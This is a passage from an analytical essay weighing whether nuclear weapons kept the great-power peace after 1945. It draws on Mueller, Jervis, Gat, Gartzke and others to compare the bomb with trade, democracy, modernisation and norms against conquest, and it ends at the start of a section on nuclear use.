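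The change should also be small. A few ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, so we can reasonably ask whether he would have invaded Iraq. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is much harder to use, because whatever had made it democratic would have changed many other things too.

Everything else in the imagined world must be compatible with the change, a requirement philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that motor vehicles would have appeared earlier instead. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology for cars could also have built railways.

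In a counterfactual, the steps from the change to its consequences should fit the known facts and rest on general principles that researchers can check in real cases. Otherwise a writer can invent a principle to suit the story. There should also be few steps, because a story with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, is only about 35 per cent likely overall. History may also return to its old course despite the change. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, compared the attack on an American base at Pleiku, which preceded escalation in Vietnam, to a streetcar, because another would come along.

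A world without nuclear weapons does badly by most of these standards. It is unclear how such a world would come about. Making nuclear fission physically impossible would mean changing the laws of nature. If the American bomb project had failed, somebody would probably have built a bomb within a decade or so, because physicists in several countries had known about fission since 1939. If Washington and Moscow had trusted each other enough to agree to ban the weapons in 1946, they would have been less likely to fight anyway.

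Fearon expects cotenability to be easier to satisfy for small causes, such as a single policy decision, than for large ones, such as nationalism. The bomb is a large cause, so even a good answer about a world without it deserves only moderate confidence, though the question is still meaningful.

### Mueller's premises and Jervis's replies

The most developed answer is Mueller's 1988 article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*. Mueller argues that the post-war world might well have turned out much the same without the bomb, for four reasons: the memory of the Second World War, the contentment of the two superpowers, Soviet ideology, and the fear that any superpower war would escalate. The political scientist Robert Jervis replied in the same issue of *International Security* with *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. He accepts more of Mueller's argument than one might expect,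 but concludes that the conventional wisdom about the bomb is correct.

The Second World War killed some 50 million people, and Mueller thinks that almost everyone who had lived through it dreaded another. But the First World War was horrific too, and the second began twenty-one years after it ended. Mueller answers that the second would probably never have happened if Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had been the only countries able to start it. This is plausible, but it means that the memory of war was not enough by itself, because it deterred only states that were not set on expansion.

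Jervis replies that the Second World War destroyed the governments that began it but not their countries. Most Germans, Japanese and Italians survived, and many later prospered. The winners did better still, and Soviet leaders may have thought the power and prestige they gained were worth the losses. A leader who remembered the war could therefore conclude that a great war is terrible for the losers but not necessarily for the winners.

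Mueller's second premise is that after 1945 the only states able to start another world war were the two big winners of the last one, each dominant in its own sphere. Apart from the division of Germany, he writes, even Hitler might have been content with the empire Stalin controlled. Jervis agrees that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied, but points out that satisfied states have gone to war before, because the steps one state takes to protect itself can make another less safe. He thinks nuclear weapons help with this problem because nobody can see a war that would destroy both sides as a way to become secure.

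The third premise is that Soviet doctrine favoured revolution, subversion and guerrilla war over invasion. Mueller quotes the memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, who says that Soviet leaders always considered war to be against their interests. Jervis doesn't contest this, and he agrees that Hitler was exceptional in risking so destructive a war for world domination. Korea is an awkward case because, as Mueller says, Stalin ordered, approved or at least tolerated an open invasion by an ally. Mueller treats the invasion as a limited probe that taught Moscow not to try again. That may be so, but it also means that doctrine alone did not rule out invasions.

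The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Mueller argues that even if the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising and wearing the Soviet Union down over several years, as the Allies had done to Germany and Japan. Stalin knew what American industry could do, because the United States had sent him more than 400,000 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots. Mueller also doubts that the United States would have disarmed as much as it did after 1945 without the bomb to rely on. This is a good use of the cotenability rule, because a world without the bomb but with the small American army of the late 1940s is probably inconsistent.

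Jervis replies that conventional wars are not always long. Germany won quickly in 1939 and 1940, and so did Israel in 1967. Without nuclear weapons, both superpowers would have kept looking for weapons and tactics that promised another such victory, and one of them might eventually have believed it had succeeded. For many years most American officials thought that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe without heavy losses. Jervis also argues that Mueller's first premise undermines his fourth. If the memory of the Second World War was so dreadful, an America driven off the continent might have made peace instead of fighting that war again.

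### Why nuclear fear might differ in kind

Mueller compares nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and major conventional war to a jump from the fifth. The first is more frightening, but nobody who finds life even minimally satisfying would make either. Jervis thinks this understates the difference in scale, which is so large that it becomes a difference in kind. It is unclear whether the societies involved in a nuclear war could ever recover.

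His other two points seem stronger because they don't depend on how many people die. The first is that neither side can win a nuclear war, which is the premise of the nuclear revolution. The second is that nuclear destruction can come within days or hours. A conventional war takes years to do comparable harm, so leaders who start one can tell themselves they will negotiate if it goes badly. In a nuclear crisis, they can't count on having time to negotiate.

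Mueller's image fits poorly because anyone who jumps from the fifth floor expects to hit the ground, whereas leaders who start wars usually expect to avoid disaster. Mueller himself says that those who began the two world wars thought they could avoid long wars of attrition. Suppose a leader sees an 80 per cent chance of a quick victory that would gain 10 units, on some scale of national benefit, and a 20 per cent chance of a long war that would lose 30. The expected result is 8 minus 6, a gain of 2, and the leader may attack. If one percentage point shifts from quick victory to a nuclear war that would lose 1,000, the expected result falls to a loss of about 8, so a small risk of nuclear war deters a leader whom a larger risk of a long war did not.

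But if the quick victory is worth only 5 units, the expected result is a loss of 2 even without nuclear weapons, so the bomb doesn't change the decision. The numbers are invented, but they show where Mueller and Jervis disagree. Mueller thinks the superpowers wanted so little from each other that no plausible war looked worthwhile. Jervis mostly agrees about what they wanted, but is less sure that they would always have judged the odds correctly or never have seen war as the safer course.

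Fearon notices a gap in Mueller's case. To show that changes in society mattered more than the bomb, Mueller would need a second imagined world, in which the bomb exists and the changes have not happened. The same applies to contentment, and the possibilities then look like this:

| | Great powers broadly content | A great power determined to expand |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | The world since 1945, or most of it | No clear case between great powers |
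| **No nuclear weapons** | Mueller expects peace; Jervis thinks war would be more likely | Europe in 1939, and war |

Mueller and Jervis are surprisingly close on the top right-hand box, where the bomb's effect would be needed most. Mueller concedes that nuclear weapons would probably make a major war less likely if a reckless fanatic led a great power, and calls them extra insurance against an unlikely calamity. Jervis warns that strongly dissatisfied states might fight even if both sides could retaliate.

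Mueller describes the peace as overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient by itself. If that is right, removing the bomb alone would have made no difference, but neither would removing Soviet doctrine or the memory of the war. By this test none of them caused the peace, so the test can't be a complete account of causation. The central claim is also about the rate of war. Insurance that is needed once in several centuries still lowers that rate, even if the need never arises in the first eighty years, so Mueller's concession is a weak version of the claim he set out to refute.

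### Waltz and Gaddis

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, gave two different accounts of the Cold War peace. In 1979 he attributed it mainly to the division of power between two states and thought nuclear fear only reinforced it. With only two superpowers, neither had to worry much about allies changing sides, and each could concentrate on keeping up with the other. He thought this division did not depend on nuclear weapons, since the United States and the Soviet Union would have been far stronger than any other state even without them.

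Waltz later put far more weight on the bomb, a position that Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz*, calls "deterrence absolutism". By 1990 Waltz held that leaders in a nuclear showdown ask only how to get out of the mess, and that any ruler, however radical, can see the folly of nuclear war. He concluded that more states should have the bomb. Jervis rejects this because he thinks the Soviet-American peace depended partly on how little the two sides wanted to change.

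Waltz's later view is also hard to test. Governments have built arsenals and written plans for winning nuclear wars, but according to Craig, Waltz dismissed such plans as "human error and folly" and looked only at what leaders did when war came close. If the plans don't count as evidence against him, almost nothing except a war between nuclear states could prove him wrong.

Mueller cites Gaddis among those who think that fear of nuclear war restrained the superpowers in crises. Gaddis's explanation combines nuclear fear, superpower balance and satellite reconnaissance. This is probably more realistic than any single cause, but the three are difficult to separate. The rockets that launched the first spy satellites came from programmes to build missiles for nuclear warheads, so without the bomb the satellites might have come much later.

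### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal. Khrushchev withdrew them after Kennedy promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The records are unusually good because Kennedy taped his advisers' meetings. Jervis argues that as historians learn more, the outcome looks increasingly like a compromise rather than an American victory. Kennedy was unwilling to push as hard as he could if that meant using force or even prolonging the confrontation. According to an account Jervis quotes, Kennedy worried less about Khrushchev's intentions than about human error somewhere down the line. This fits the argument about speed, since a local mistake matters more when the weapons leave little time to correct it.

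The evidence on Khrushchev is less one-sided. Drawing on Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, Mueller writes that memories of the two world wars seem to have affected Khrushchev as much as the prospect of nuclear destruction. If so, Khrushchev was partly afraid of another world war, which Mueller argues was frightening enough to deter the superpowers even without nuclear weapons.

The Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence for the nuclear peace than it first appears. The crisis was about nuclear weapons, so we can't ask how it would have ended without them. In a world without the bomb, the United States might have invaded Cuba, and the Soviet Union could have done little about it so far from home. The invasion would probably not have become a great-power war. So even if nuclear fear restrained both leaders in 1962, as it may well have, it may not have prevented a great-power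 war that would otherwise have happened.

### Berlin, 1948 to 1961

After 1945 the Western powers occupied the western half of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Stalin blockaded it in 1948 and 1949, and Khrushchev threatened its status again from late 1958. During the first crisis, only the United States had the bomb. It supplied the city by air, and Stalin did not shoot the aircraft down. He may have feared American bombs or American industrial strength, or he may have expected the airlift to fail. His restraint fits Mueller's account about as well as Jervis's.

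The Western records are more revealing for the second crisis. The historian Francis Gavin draws on them in *Book Review Roundtable*, where he discusses Jervis's work. He writes that Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both knew they could not hold West Berlin against a determined attack. Only the threat of nuclear war made a defence conceivable. The same threat made compromise difficult, because a retreat might have persuaded other allies that the American guarantee was worthless. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, thought the city had little material importance but feared the psychological effect of giving way. Gavin concludes that nuclear weapons may have caused the crisis, kept it from becoming a war, and prevented a settlement.

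He reasons that without the bomb the United States would hardly have guaranteed a city a hundred miles inside enemy territory, surrounded by much stronger forces. The point about geography is persuasive. The point about forces is less so, because if Mueller is right that an America without the bomb would have kept a larger army, the balance around Berlin might have been different. Khrushchev also had a reason to act that had little to do with nuclear weapons, since large numbers of East Germans were leaving for the West through the city until the Wall went up in August 1961.

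*Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller, 2018) bases its account of wider Soviet motives on the work of the historian Vojtech Mastny, who examined the records of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe. Mastny found that all of the pact's war scenarios presumed a war started by NATO, and concluded that nuclear deterrence was irrelevant to an enemy that did not wish to attack. This is probably the best archival evidence for Mueller's view. But the pact dates from 1955, so its planners always had to take nuclear weapons into account. A Soviet Union that never wanted Western Europe would have left such plans, but so might one that had considered attacking and been deterred by the bomb. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised containment, also believed that Soviet leaders would not have attacked even without the bomb. He knew them well, but his judgement is not a record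 of their reasoning.

### What the records could settle

Process tracing means following a decision through the letters, minutes and orders of the people who made it. Levy thinks counterfactual arguments about a particular case need it, since it can show which options leaders seriously considered and sometimes what they meant to do if circumstances changed.

Some documents about nuclear fear don't help us decide between Mueller and Jervis. Mueller accepts that leaders knew how terrible a nuclear war would be, so a transcript in which Kennedy worries about one is about as likely on Mueller's account as on Jervis's.

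A document would count heavily against Mueller if it showed that a government wanted something enough to fight for it, expected to win a conventional war with tolerable losses, and held back because of nuclear weapons. Soviet minutes from 1948 or 1961 showing this would be hard for him to explain. Staff papers that forecast a quick victory in Europe would help Jervis only a little, because general staffs prepare for many wars that their governments don't want.

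Jervis's theory would be weaker if records showed that leaders rejected war because of the harm conventional fighting would do, even when they thought they could avoid nuclear retaliation. Something close to this happened around 1950, when some Americans proposed a preventive atomic war against the Soviet Union. Mueller notes that General Omar Bradley and others called the idea folly, because the Soviet army would respond by attacking Western Europe and begin an "extended, bloody and horrible" struggle like the Second World War. This supports Mueller, but only to a limited extent, because Jervis's theory is mainly about a time when each side could destroy the other.

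Governments' behaviour after that time is more of a problem for Jervis. In 1989 he wrote that if the theory of the nuclear revolution was right, crises would be rare and political outcomes would have little to do with who had more weapons. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who contributed to the same roundtable, replies that American leaders kept seeking nuclear superiority and missile defences, as if they did not accept that both sides were vulnerable. Jervis argued that they still thought in pre-nuclear terms. That may be true, but it makes it harder to credit the peace to leaders' fear of mutual destruction. The best defence is that leaders who plan confidently in peacetime may become cautious in a crisis, and Kennedy's conduct in 1962 gives this some support.

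Even perfect records of a crisis that established that fear of nuclear war changed a decision could not establish whether fear of a conventional war would have changed it too, because the leaders never had to decide under that condition. Process tracing can make an answer more or less plausible by showing how badly leaders wanted to press on and what losses they expected from a conventional war.

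Individual crises also can't show how often nuclear weapons prevented war. Fearon points out that imagined cases have no frequencies to count, and historians choose the real ones because they were dramatic. Suppose complete archives showed that nuclear fear had stopped a war in five crises. If three of those crises would never have arisen without nuclear weapons, as may be true of Cuba and Berlin, the bomb prevented two wars in those crises, not five. It may also have prevented others by making leaders too cautious to start a crisis.

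## Trade, democracy and modernisation as rival causes

Mueller and Jervis disagree about which kind of war leaders feared. Other scholars put more weight on what leaders could still gain by fighting, and think that trade, wealth or democratic government had made war unattractive to great powers, with or without the bomb. All three spread over the past two centuries and were strong in the West after 1945. Researchers can therefore easily credit one with the effect of another, or the bomb with the effect of all three.

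### How each is supposed to prevent war

The commercial peace is the claim that trade makes war less likely. War usually cuts off trade between the two sides and forces both into worse markets, so states that trade heavily with each other have more to lose from fighting. The British politician Richard Cobden argued this in the nineteenth century, and the writer Norman Angell repeated it shortly before 1914.

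The political scientist James Morrow pointed out that if trade makes one government reluctant to fight, its opponent can press harder, and the two effects may cancel out. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, in *Investing in the Peace*, also find it implausible that trade keeps the peace through such reluctance, and propose that economic ties help governments signal that they are serious. Wars can begin because neither side believes the other's threats. A government whose threats frighten investors loses capital, and a government that was only bluffing would be less willing to accept that loss. Its rival can therefore learn that it is serious before fighting starts, and the two can settle.

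Wealth is supposed to prevent war by making conquest less profitable. A conqueror who takes the land in a farming economy takes most of the wealth, but most wealth in an industrial economy comes from capital and skills, which are harder to seize. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, adds that rich countries pay high wages, so an occupying army costs them a lot, while the basic goods it could extract have become cheaper, so it makes more sense to buy them. He notes that Hitler demanded farmland in the east just as Germans were leaving their own eastern farms for jobs in Hamburg and the Ruhr.

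But wealth also pays for fleets and air forces. Gartzke's earlier work found that developed states fight less over territory and more over policy, often far from home. He expects wars between developed states to be especially bloody when the policy at stake is fundamental, as in the world wars. The Cold War was largely a contest over ideology and alignment, so wealth may have removed a territorial motive for war that the superpowers hardly had.

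The democratic peace is the claim that democracies rarely fight each other. One explanation is that elected leaders answer to the people who pay for a war and die in it. Another is that democracies fight harder once at war, which makes them unattractive opponents, especially to each other. In *Is War Declining*, the war scholar Azar Gat (2019) stresses habit instead. Citizens who settle their disputes at home by law come to expect the same abroad, and they find it hard to justify ruling foreigners without their consent.

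### What the statistics support

The evidence for the democratic peace is unusually strong. Researchers measure its strength by calculating how common a hidden cause would have to be to produce the same pattern. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, for example, a gene that caused both smoking and cancer could account for the whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) applies this reasoning to pairs of states. A hidden cause would have to be forty-seven times more common in democratic pairs than in other pairs to explain away the peace between democracies. By this measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

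In a 2007 article, *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke had already argued that economic development, open financial markets and shared interests account for the peace that others attribute to democracy. The appendix to *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tests his variables decade by decade. Only financial openness in the 1980s differs enough between democratic and other pairs of countries to be a possible confounder, and only for one way of measuring conflict and democracy. This seriously weakens the capitalist explanation but does not rule it out. There are no data on financial openness for the 1950s, and the measure of trade does not vary in the 1960s, so the test provides little evidence about the economic explanations in those decades.

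Several studies, including work by Michael Mousseau and John Oneal, find that democracy reduces conflict only among wealthy states. If so, wealth should be treated as a condition for democracy's effect as well as a confounder.

Results for wealth alone are weaker. Gartzke lists several older tests, beginning with Richardson's, that found no significant link between income per head and whether states fight. Charles Boehmer and David Sobek later found that states with middling incomes fight most, since poor states can seldom afford to fight abroad and rich ones have less reason to. A test for a straight-line relationship could easily miss this pattern.

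The evidence on trade is more divided. *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) defends the commercial peace, and an earlier draft surveys both sides. Oneal and Bruce Russett found that from 1950 to 1985, pairs of states that traded more relative to national income had fewer conflicts. Katherine Barbieri found the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Omar Keshk and two colleagues tested whether peace causes trade, since firms avoid countries that their own government may soon be fighting. They concluded that conflict probably affects trade more than trade affects conflict. In 2007 Siverson and Ward, with Xun Cao, accounted for distance and for disputes drawing in other states, and found no relationship between trade and conflict, a result that Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge.

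Even if the trade and democracy theories are right about states in general, they cover few of the pairs that matter for the long peace. The standard list has five great powers from 1950 to 1990, which make ten pairs. Only the United States, Britain and France were democracies, so the democratic peace covers three pairs. Six others consisted of a democracy and a communist state, and the last was the Soviet Union and China, which fought on their border in 1969. Gat points out that the communist powers also largely stayed out of world trade. So neither trade nor democracy can do much to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight, and the nuclear explanation is strongest for that pair.

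### The timing test

If great-power war was already becoming rarer in the nineteenth century, nuclear weapons did not start the decline, although they may have prolonged or strengthened it.

Gat makes the best-known argument of this kind. In *Is War Declining?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2021), he notes that the two longest great-power peaces before the present one lasted 43 years, from 1871 to 1914, and 39 years, from 1815 to 1854. The three longest great-power peaces in modern history have therefore all come since 1815, and two ended long before Hiroshima. He adds that in the century after 1815, wars among industrialising countries fell to about a third of their earlier frequency. Austria and Prussia, neither a democracy, fought a third to a quarter as many wars as in the century before.

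Gat calls his explanation the modernisation peace. Before industry, wealth grew so slowly that a state could get rich quickly only at another's expense. Industrial growth has since raised wealth per head thirty- to fifty-fold, and investing at home became a better way to get rich than conquest. Industry also produced goods for sale abroad, and open markets let a country profit from land it did not own. Gat thinks war declined because peace became more profitable. He rejects the common view that war became too destructive, because he thinks its losses did not grow relative to population and wealth. Athens lost between a quarter and a third of its population in the Peloponnesian War, a larger share than Germany lost in both world wars combined.

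Gat leaves out both the Russo-Japanese War and the Korean War, which is at least consistent. Siverson and Ward think the peace before 1914 was more remarkable than the one after 1945, because there were more pairs of great powers that could have fought.

Gat also says that the clustering of long peaces after 1815 cannot be accidental, which is too strong. The years since 1815 make up about two fifths of the time since 1495, a common starting date for the modern system of great powers. If the three longest peaces had fallen at random, the chance that all three came after 1815 would be roughly 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6 per cent. Even that figure understates the chance of finding such a cluster by accident, because Gat already knew when the long peaces occurred when he chose 1815.

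Longer records partly support him. Levy (2017) finds in *War and Peace* that great-power wars became steadily rarer over five centuries, though they also became more severe. A working paper from Royal Holloway, *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025), extends Levy's data and tests whether great-power war became less frequent. It finds a sustained fall in Western Europe that began well before 1945, and disputes accounts that attribute the later peace solely to nuclear deterrence.

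The two world wars are the obvious objection. In Cato Unbound's *A Response and a Question* (2011), the political scientist Bartosz Stanislawski notes that someone who looked at the same downward trend in early 1939 would have had good reason for optimism. Gat answers that the great powers had abandoned the conditions for peace. From the late nineteenth century they returned to tariffs and divided much of the world into empires. In the Depression, Britain, France and the United States largely closed their markets, which gave Germany and Japan, with their smaller territories, a reason to seize more. This explains the 1930s fairly well but 1914 less well, since by Gat's own figures exports and imports equalled around half of national income in Britain and France at the start of the twentieth century, and more than a third in Germany.

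The trend is also limited to Western Europe. The Royal Holloway paper calls it meaningful but localised, and warns against generalising from it. The wars that people fear most today would involve two of the United States, Russia and China, none of which is in Western Europe. A decline in wars between France and its neighbours is weak evidence about wars between these powers.

The timing test also counts against Gat's explanation. In 1815 Britain was the only great power with much modern industry, and it did not adopt free trade until the 1840s. The peace of 1815 to 1854 therefore began before its supposed cause had reached Austria, Prussia or Russia. Then, as industry spread across the continent, the great powers fought four wars with each other in seventeen years. If Levy is right that the decline goes back five centuries, industry cannot have started it. According to a PRIO review of his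 book, Braumoeller attributes peaceful periods to international orders such as the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation that the great powers set up after defeating Napoleon. This explanation fits the dates of the peace that began in 1815 better than industry does.

Some researchers doubt that there was a general decline in war. In *The Frequency of Wars*, Harrison and Wolf (2011) find that wars have become steadily more frequent since 1870, despite more trade and democracy, and look to states' capacity to wage war for an explanation. Spagat notes that in the Project Mars data, soldiers' deaths in war, relative to world population, occurred at more than twice the rate in the nineteenth century as after 1950. In the Correlates of War data, the rates for the two periods are about equal. These findings concern war in general, so they don't contradict the gaps Gat identifies between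 great-power wars, but they make it harder to say that modernisation had pacified the world by 1900.

### Trade and the war of 1914

Critics of the commercial peace usually begin with the First World War. In 1913, the year before Germany and Russia went to war, Russia did 45 per cent of its trade with Germany, and Germany did 13 per cent of its trade with Russia.

Gartzke and Lupu review several answers from the defenders. Oneal and Russett say that trade prevents war only between democracies, and that Germany was not democratic enough. They and Richard Rosecrance also argue that the economic ties of 1914 were too shallow. Rosecrance adds that European leaders misjudged how much a war would cost them. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney think researchers should measure tariffs instead of trade. Between 1865 and 1914, states with lower trade barriers were less prone to conflict, and Germany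 and Russia had been raising tariffs against each other before the war.

Gartzke and Lupu answer that Europe in 1914 had two economies. On average, two countries in the group made up of the Western powers and Russia traded about seventeen times as much with each other as two eastern powers did. From 1871 onwards, crises among Britain, France, Germany and Russia generally ended peacefully, whereas crises in the east often led to war. The war of 1914 also began in the east, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Germany and Russia had each backed down in earlier Balkan crises, and each then tightened its alliance to prove that it would stand firm next time. In effect, this let allies with little trade to lose decide whether to go to war.

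Gartzke and Lupu also fairly point out that one war does not refute the theory that trade makes war less likely, and that choosing to study 1914 because war broke out overlooks the crises that ended without one. But the defence adds conditions to the theory. Trade now keeps the peace only if the states are democratic, or tariffs are low, or no ally draws them into a war, and a theory with enough conditions can be reconciled with any war. Gartzke and Lupu admit that they do not show leaders backing down for fear of losing trade. They suspect that the leaders who cared most about trade avoided crises altogether and so left no record of it. Historians of nuclear deterrence face the same difficulty.

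In early 1914, the evidence that trade kept the peace looked much like the evidence today that nuclear weapons do. Europe's great powers had not fought each other for more than four decades and had settled several dangerous crises. The nuclear record is about twice as long, so it is stronger evidence of the same kind.

Gartzke and Lupu used the same argument to make a forecast in *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war* (2014). They expected trade to restrain China and Japan, and saw more danger in states with weaker economic ties, such as North Korea. They placed Russia "on the cusp" because it depended on energy exports. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine eight years later fits that warning. It fits the wider theory less well, because the European Union was the main buyer of Russia's energy and the prospect of losing that market did not stop the invasion.

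### Where the dispute stands

Gat restated his case in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in November 2024, and his subtitle called the modernisation peace "the Explanation that Refutes or Subsumes All Others". The following June the journal printed *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025), a sixty-two-page exchange about his argument. Its sixteen authors included most of the leading advocates of the rival explanations, who take very different positions in their other work. Oneal combines trade with democracy, Mousseau argues that democracy depends on economic development, and Spagat mainly asks whether the data show a decline in war and when it began.

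Dale Copeland's theory, which Snyder (2015) reviews in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, is that the effect of trade depends on what leaders expect. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, but one that expects its suppliers to cut it off may decide to fight while it still can. Japan did so in 1941, after the United States stopped selling it oil. Gartzke objects that this adds little, because the cost of losing trade always lies in the future. He is right logically, but researchers measure present trade, and Copeland's theory explains why the same amount of trade might calm one government and alarm another.

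In the 2011 Cato Unbound discussion, John Owen suggested that trade and democracy reinforce each other, and that American dominance may have given rise to both. If so, American dominance could confound the apparent effect of each on peace, since a dominant United States might spread trade and democracy and separately deter war. Andrew Mack, who had opened the discussion, replied in *Some Final Responses* that the idea was interesting but very difficult to demonstrate. In *The Perils of Nuclear Peace*, Owen also accepts that nuclear deterrence has worked, but warns that a single failure could be catastrophic.

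Gat's theory has become narrower in one respect. In *After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Is the Decline of War a Delusion?* (2024), he argued that the developed countries form a "zone of peace" and that war persists among and against the less developed ones. This accounts for the war in Ukraine, but it leaves Russia and China outside the zone. In 2021 Gat put China's output per head at a quarter to a sixth of the developed world's, and left open whether greater wealth would make China more cautious or more assertive. The modernisation peace therefore gives little assurance that the United States will avoid war with either of its main rivals. Gat does not rely on modernisation alone, since he calls nuclear weapons a crucial factor in the further decline of major war after 1945.

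### When two causes are each enough

Trade and the bomb may have overdetermined the peace, as Mueller thinks other causes did. If each was enough by itself to prevent great-power war after 1945, only a world without both would have gone back to war, as the third column of the table shows. The last two columns show a less extreme case, in which great powers with neither would fight two wars per century, and trade and the bomb each prevent four out of five wars that would otherwise happen.

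| Open trade | Nuclear weapons | Outcome if each is sufficient | Wars per century if each prevents four in five | Chance of 81 years without war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Peace | 0.08 | 94% |
| Yes | No | Peace | 0.4 | 72% |
| No | Yes | Peace | 0.4 | 72% |
| No | No | War | 2 | 20% |

Mueller, who relies more on the memory of the world wars than on trade, asks whether the peace would have lasted without nuclear weapons. Waltz, in his later work, asks whether nuclear weapons would have kept the peace whatever else had been different. They can both be right, because if each cause was sufficient on its own, the bomb was sufficient but unnecessary. Much of the argument between their followers comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

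The claim that the bomb made great-power war less frequent is closer to Mueller's question, because it compares the world after 1945 with the same world minus the bomb. The claim is false under strict overdetermination. It is true in the less extreme case, because removing the bomb makes war five times as frequent even when trade is open. Even without the bomb, though, 81 years would probably pass without a war. A historian who asked only whether the peace would have lasted until now would therefore conclude that the bomb was probably unnecessary, and would miss most of its effect on the frequency of war.

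In this example, the bomb also prevents more wars without open trade, about three every two centuries, than with it, about one every three centuries. Someone who expects the great powers to close their markets again, as they did in the 1930s, should therefore value nuclear deterrence more highly than someone who expects trade to stay open.

Two historical cases roughly match the two middle rows. Europe between 1871 and 1914 had extensive trade and no nuclear weapons, and the period ended in a world war, so trade on that scale was not sufficient for peace. The United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and very little trade, and they never fought a war with each other, as we would expect if nuclear weapons were sufficient for peace. But they had not fought one before 1945 either, and afterwards both remembered the Second World War and had much of what they wanted.

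## Norms as a cause of peace and as an effect of the bomb

Few people who remember the Second World War are still alive, so if the war still makes leaders cautious, it probably does so through a norm, a standard of conduct that states expect each other to follow and condemn each other for breaking. Norms complicate the nuclear dispute more than trade does, because the bomb did little to create trade but may have created some of the norms that compete with it as explanations for the long peace.

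The dispute involves three norms. One forbids states to take territory by force, another forbids the use of nuclear weapons, and the broadest is the aversion to great-power war that Mueller relies on. A state can break one and keep the others. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine since 2022, but it has not used nuclear weapons or gone to war with NATO.

Arguments about norms easily become circular. Someone notices that states seldom do something, infers that a norm forbids it, and then cites the norm to explain why they seldom do it. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, criticises some well-known studies of conquest for doing little more than this. Better evidence would be a case in which a government wanted to do the forbidden thing, could have done it without unacceptable losses, and held back because of how others would judge it.

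### Conquest

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, argued that states had largely stopped using force to move borders. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, reproduces his figures. Between 1815 and 1917, 20 of 25 territorial conflicts moved a border, compared with 12 of 40 between 1946 and 2000. This fall from 80 to 30 per cent looks like the effect of a norm, but conflicts that moved a border occurred about once every five years in both periods. Each state was less likely to lose land after 1945 because there were far more states, but states seem to have failed more often at taking land rather than stopped trying.

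Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected more complete data and found a smaller change. O'Mahoney reports that Zacher found 27 per cent of conflicts in the second half of the twentieth century redistributed territory, and that consistent criteria raise the figure to 59 per cent. Attempts to conquer whole states almost disappeared, but seizures of small areas did not become rarer. The usual method is now the fait accompli, in which a state quickly takes a small piece of land and bets that the owner will not fight for it. The share of attempts aimed at uninhabited land rose from 28 per cent before 1980 to 60 per cent since then, and the share aimed at places without a garrison rose from 31 to 60 per cent.

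Altman concludes that states are avoiding war, not conquest, and that conquest changed because war declined. If he is right, the norm against conquest cannot explain much of the long peace. In *Taking Territory* (2026), he examines 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and finds that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945, according to a summary by New Books Network.

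O'Mahoney thinks a norm explains the same pattern. When Frederick II of Prussia took Silesia from Austria in the 1740s, a peace treaty gave him the rights to it, and even the Austrian empress treated the transfer as a fact. When Israel captured the West Bank and other territories in 1967, it got ceasefires and condemnation. War no longer gives the winner a legal title, so states call their wars something else, prefer operations that look less like war, and refuse to recognise each other's gains. States formally declared about 65 per cent of wars in the nineteenth century and at most 9 per cent after 1945. Peace treaties ended more than 70 per cent of interstate wars before 1950 and 15 per cent afterwards.

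The best evidence of actual restraint is the return of captured land. Fewer than 5 per cent of peace accords before 1919 restored the previous border, compared with more than 90 per cent after 1970. A winner giving land back is close to the evidence a sceptic should ask for, although some winners may have acted under pressure from a superpower or decided that the land was not worth holding.

In the review *Is War in Decline?*, Tanisha Fazal accepts that the conduct of war has changed but argues that norms, laws and institutions have affected how states present war more than whether they fight. Governments under pressure to comply can follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, for example by fighting without declaring war. This seems the fairest reading of the evidence on declarations and treaties, which doesn't measure how often wars begin. Fazal allows that talking about war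 as a bad thing may eventually make states treat it as one.

The norm's effect is also uneven. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, tests the claim that the norm has made states more likely to survive since 1945. It finds that in the developing world only "territorial contenders" became safer. These groups govern territory as a state would but lack recognition, and the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. The earlier finding that recognised states became safer therefore depends on the developed world, where wealth, American alliances and nuclear weapons could each explain it.

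### Nuclear use

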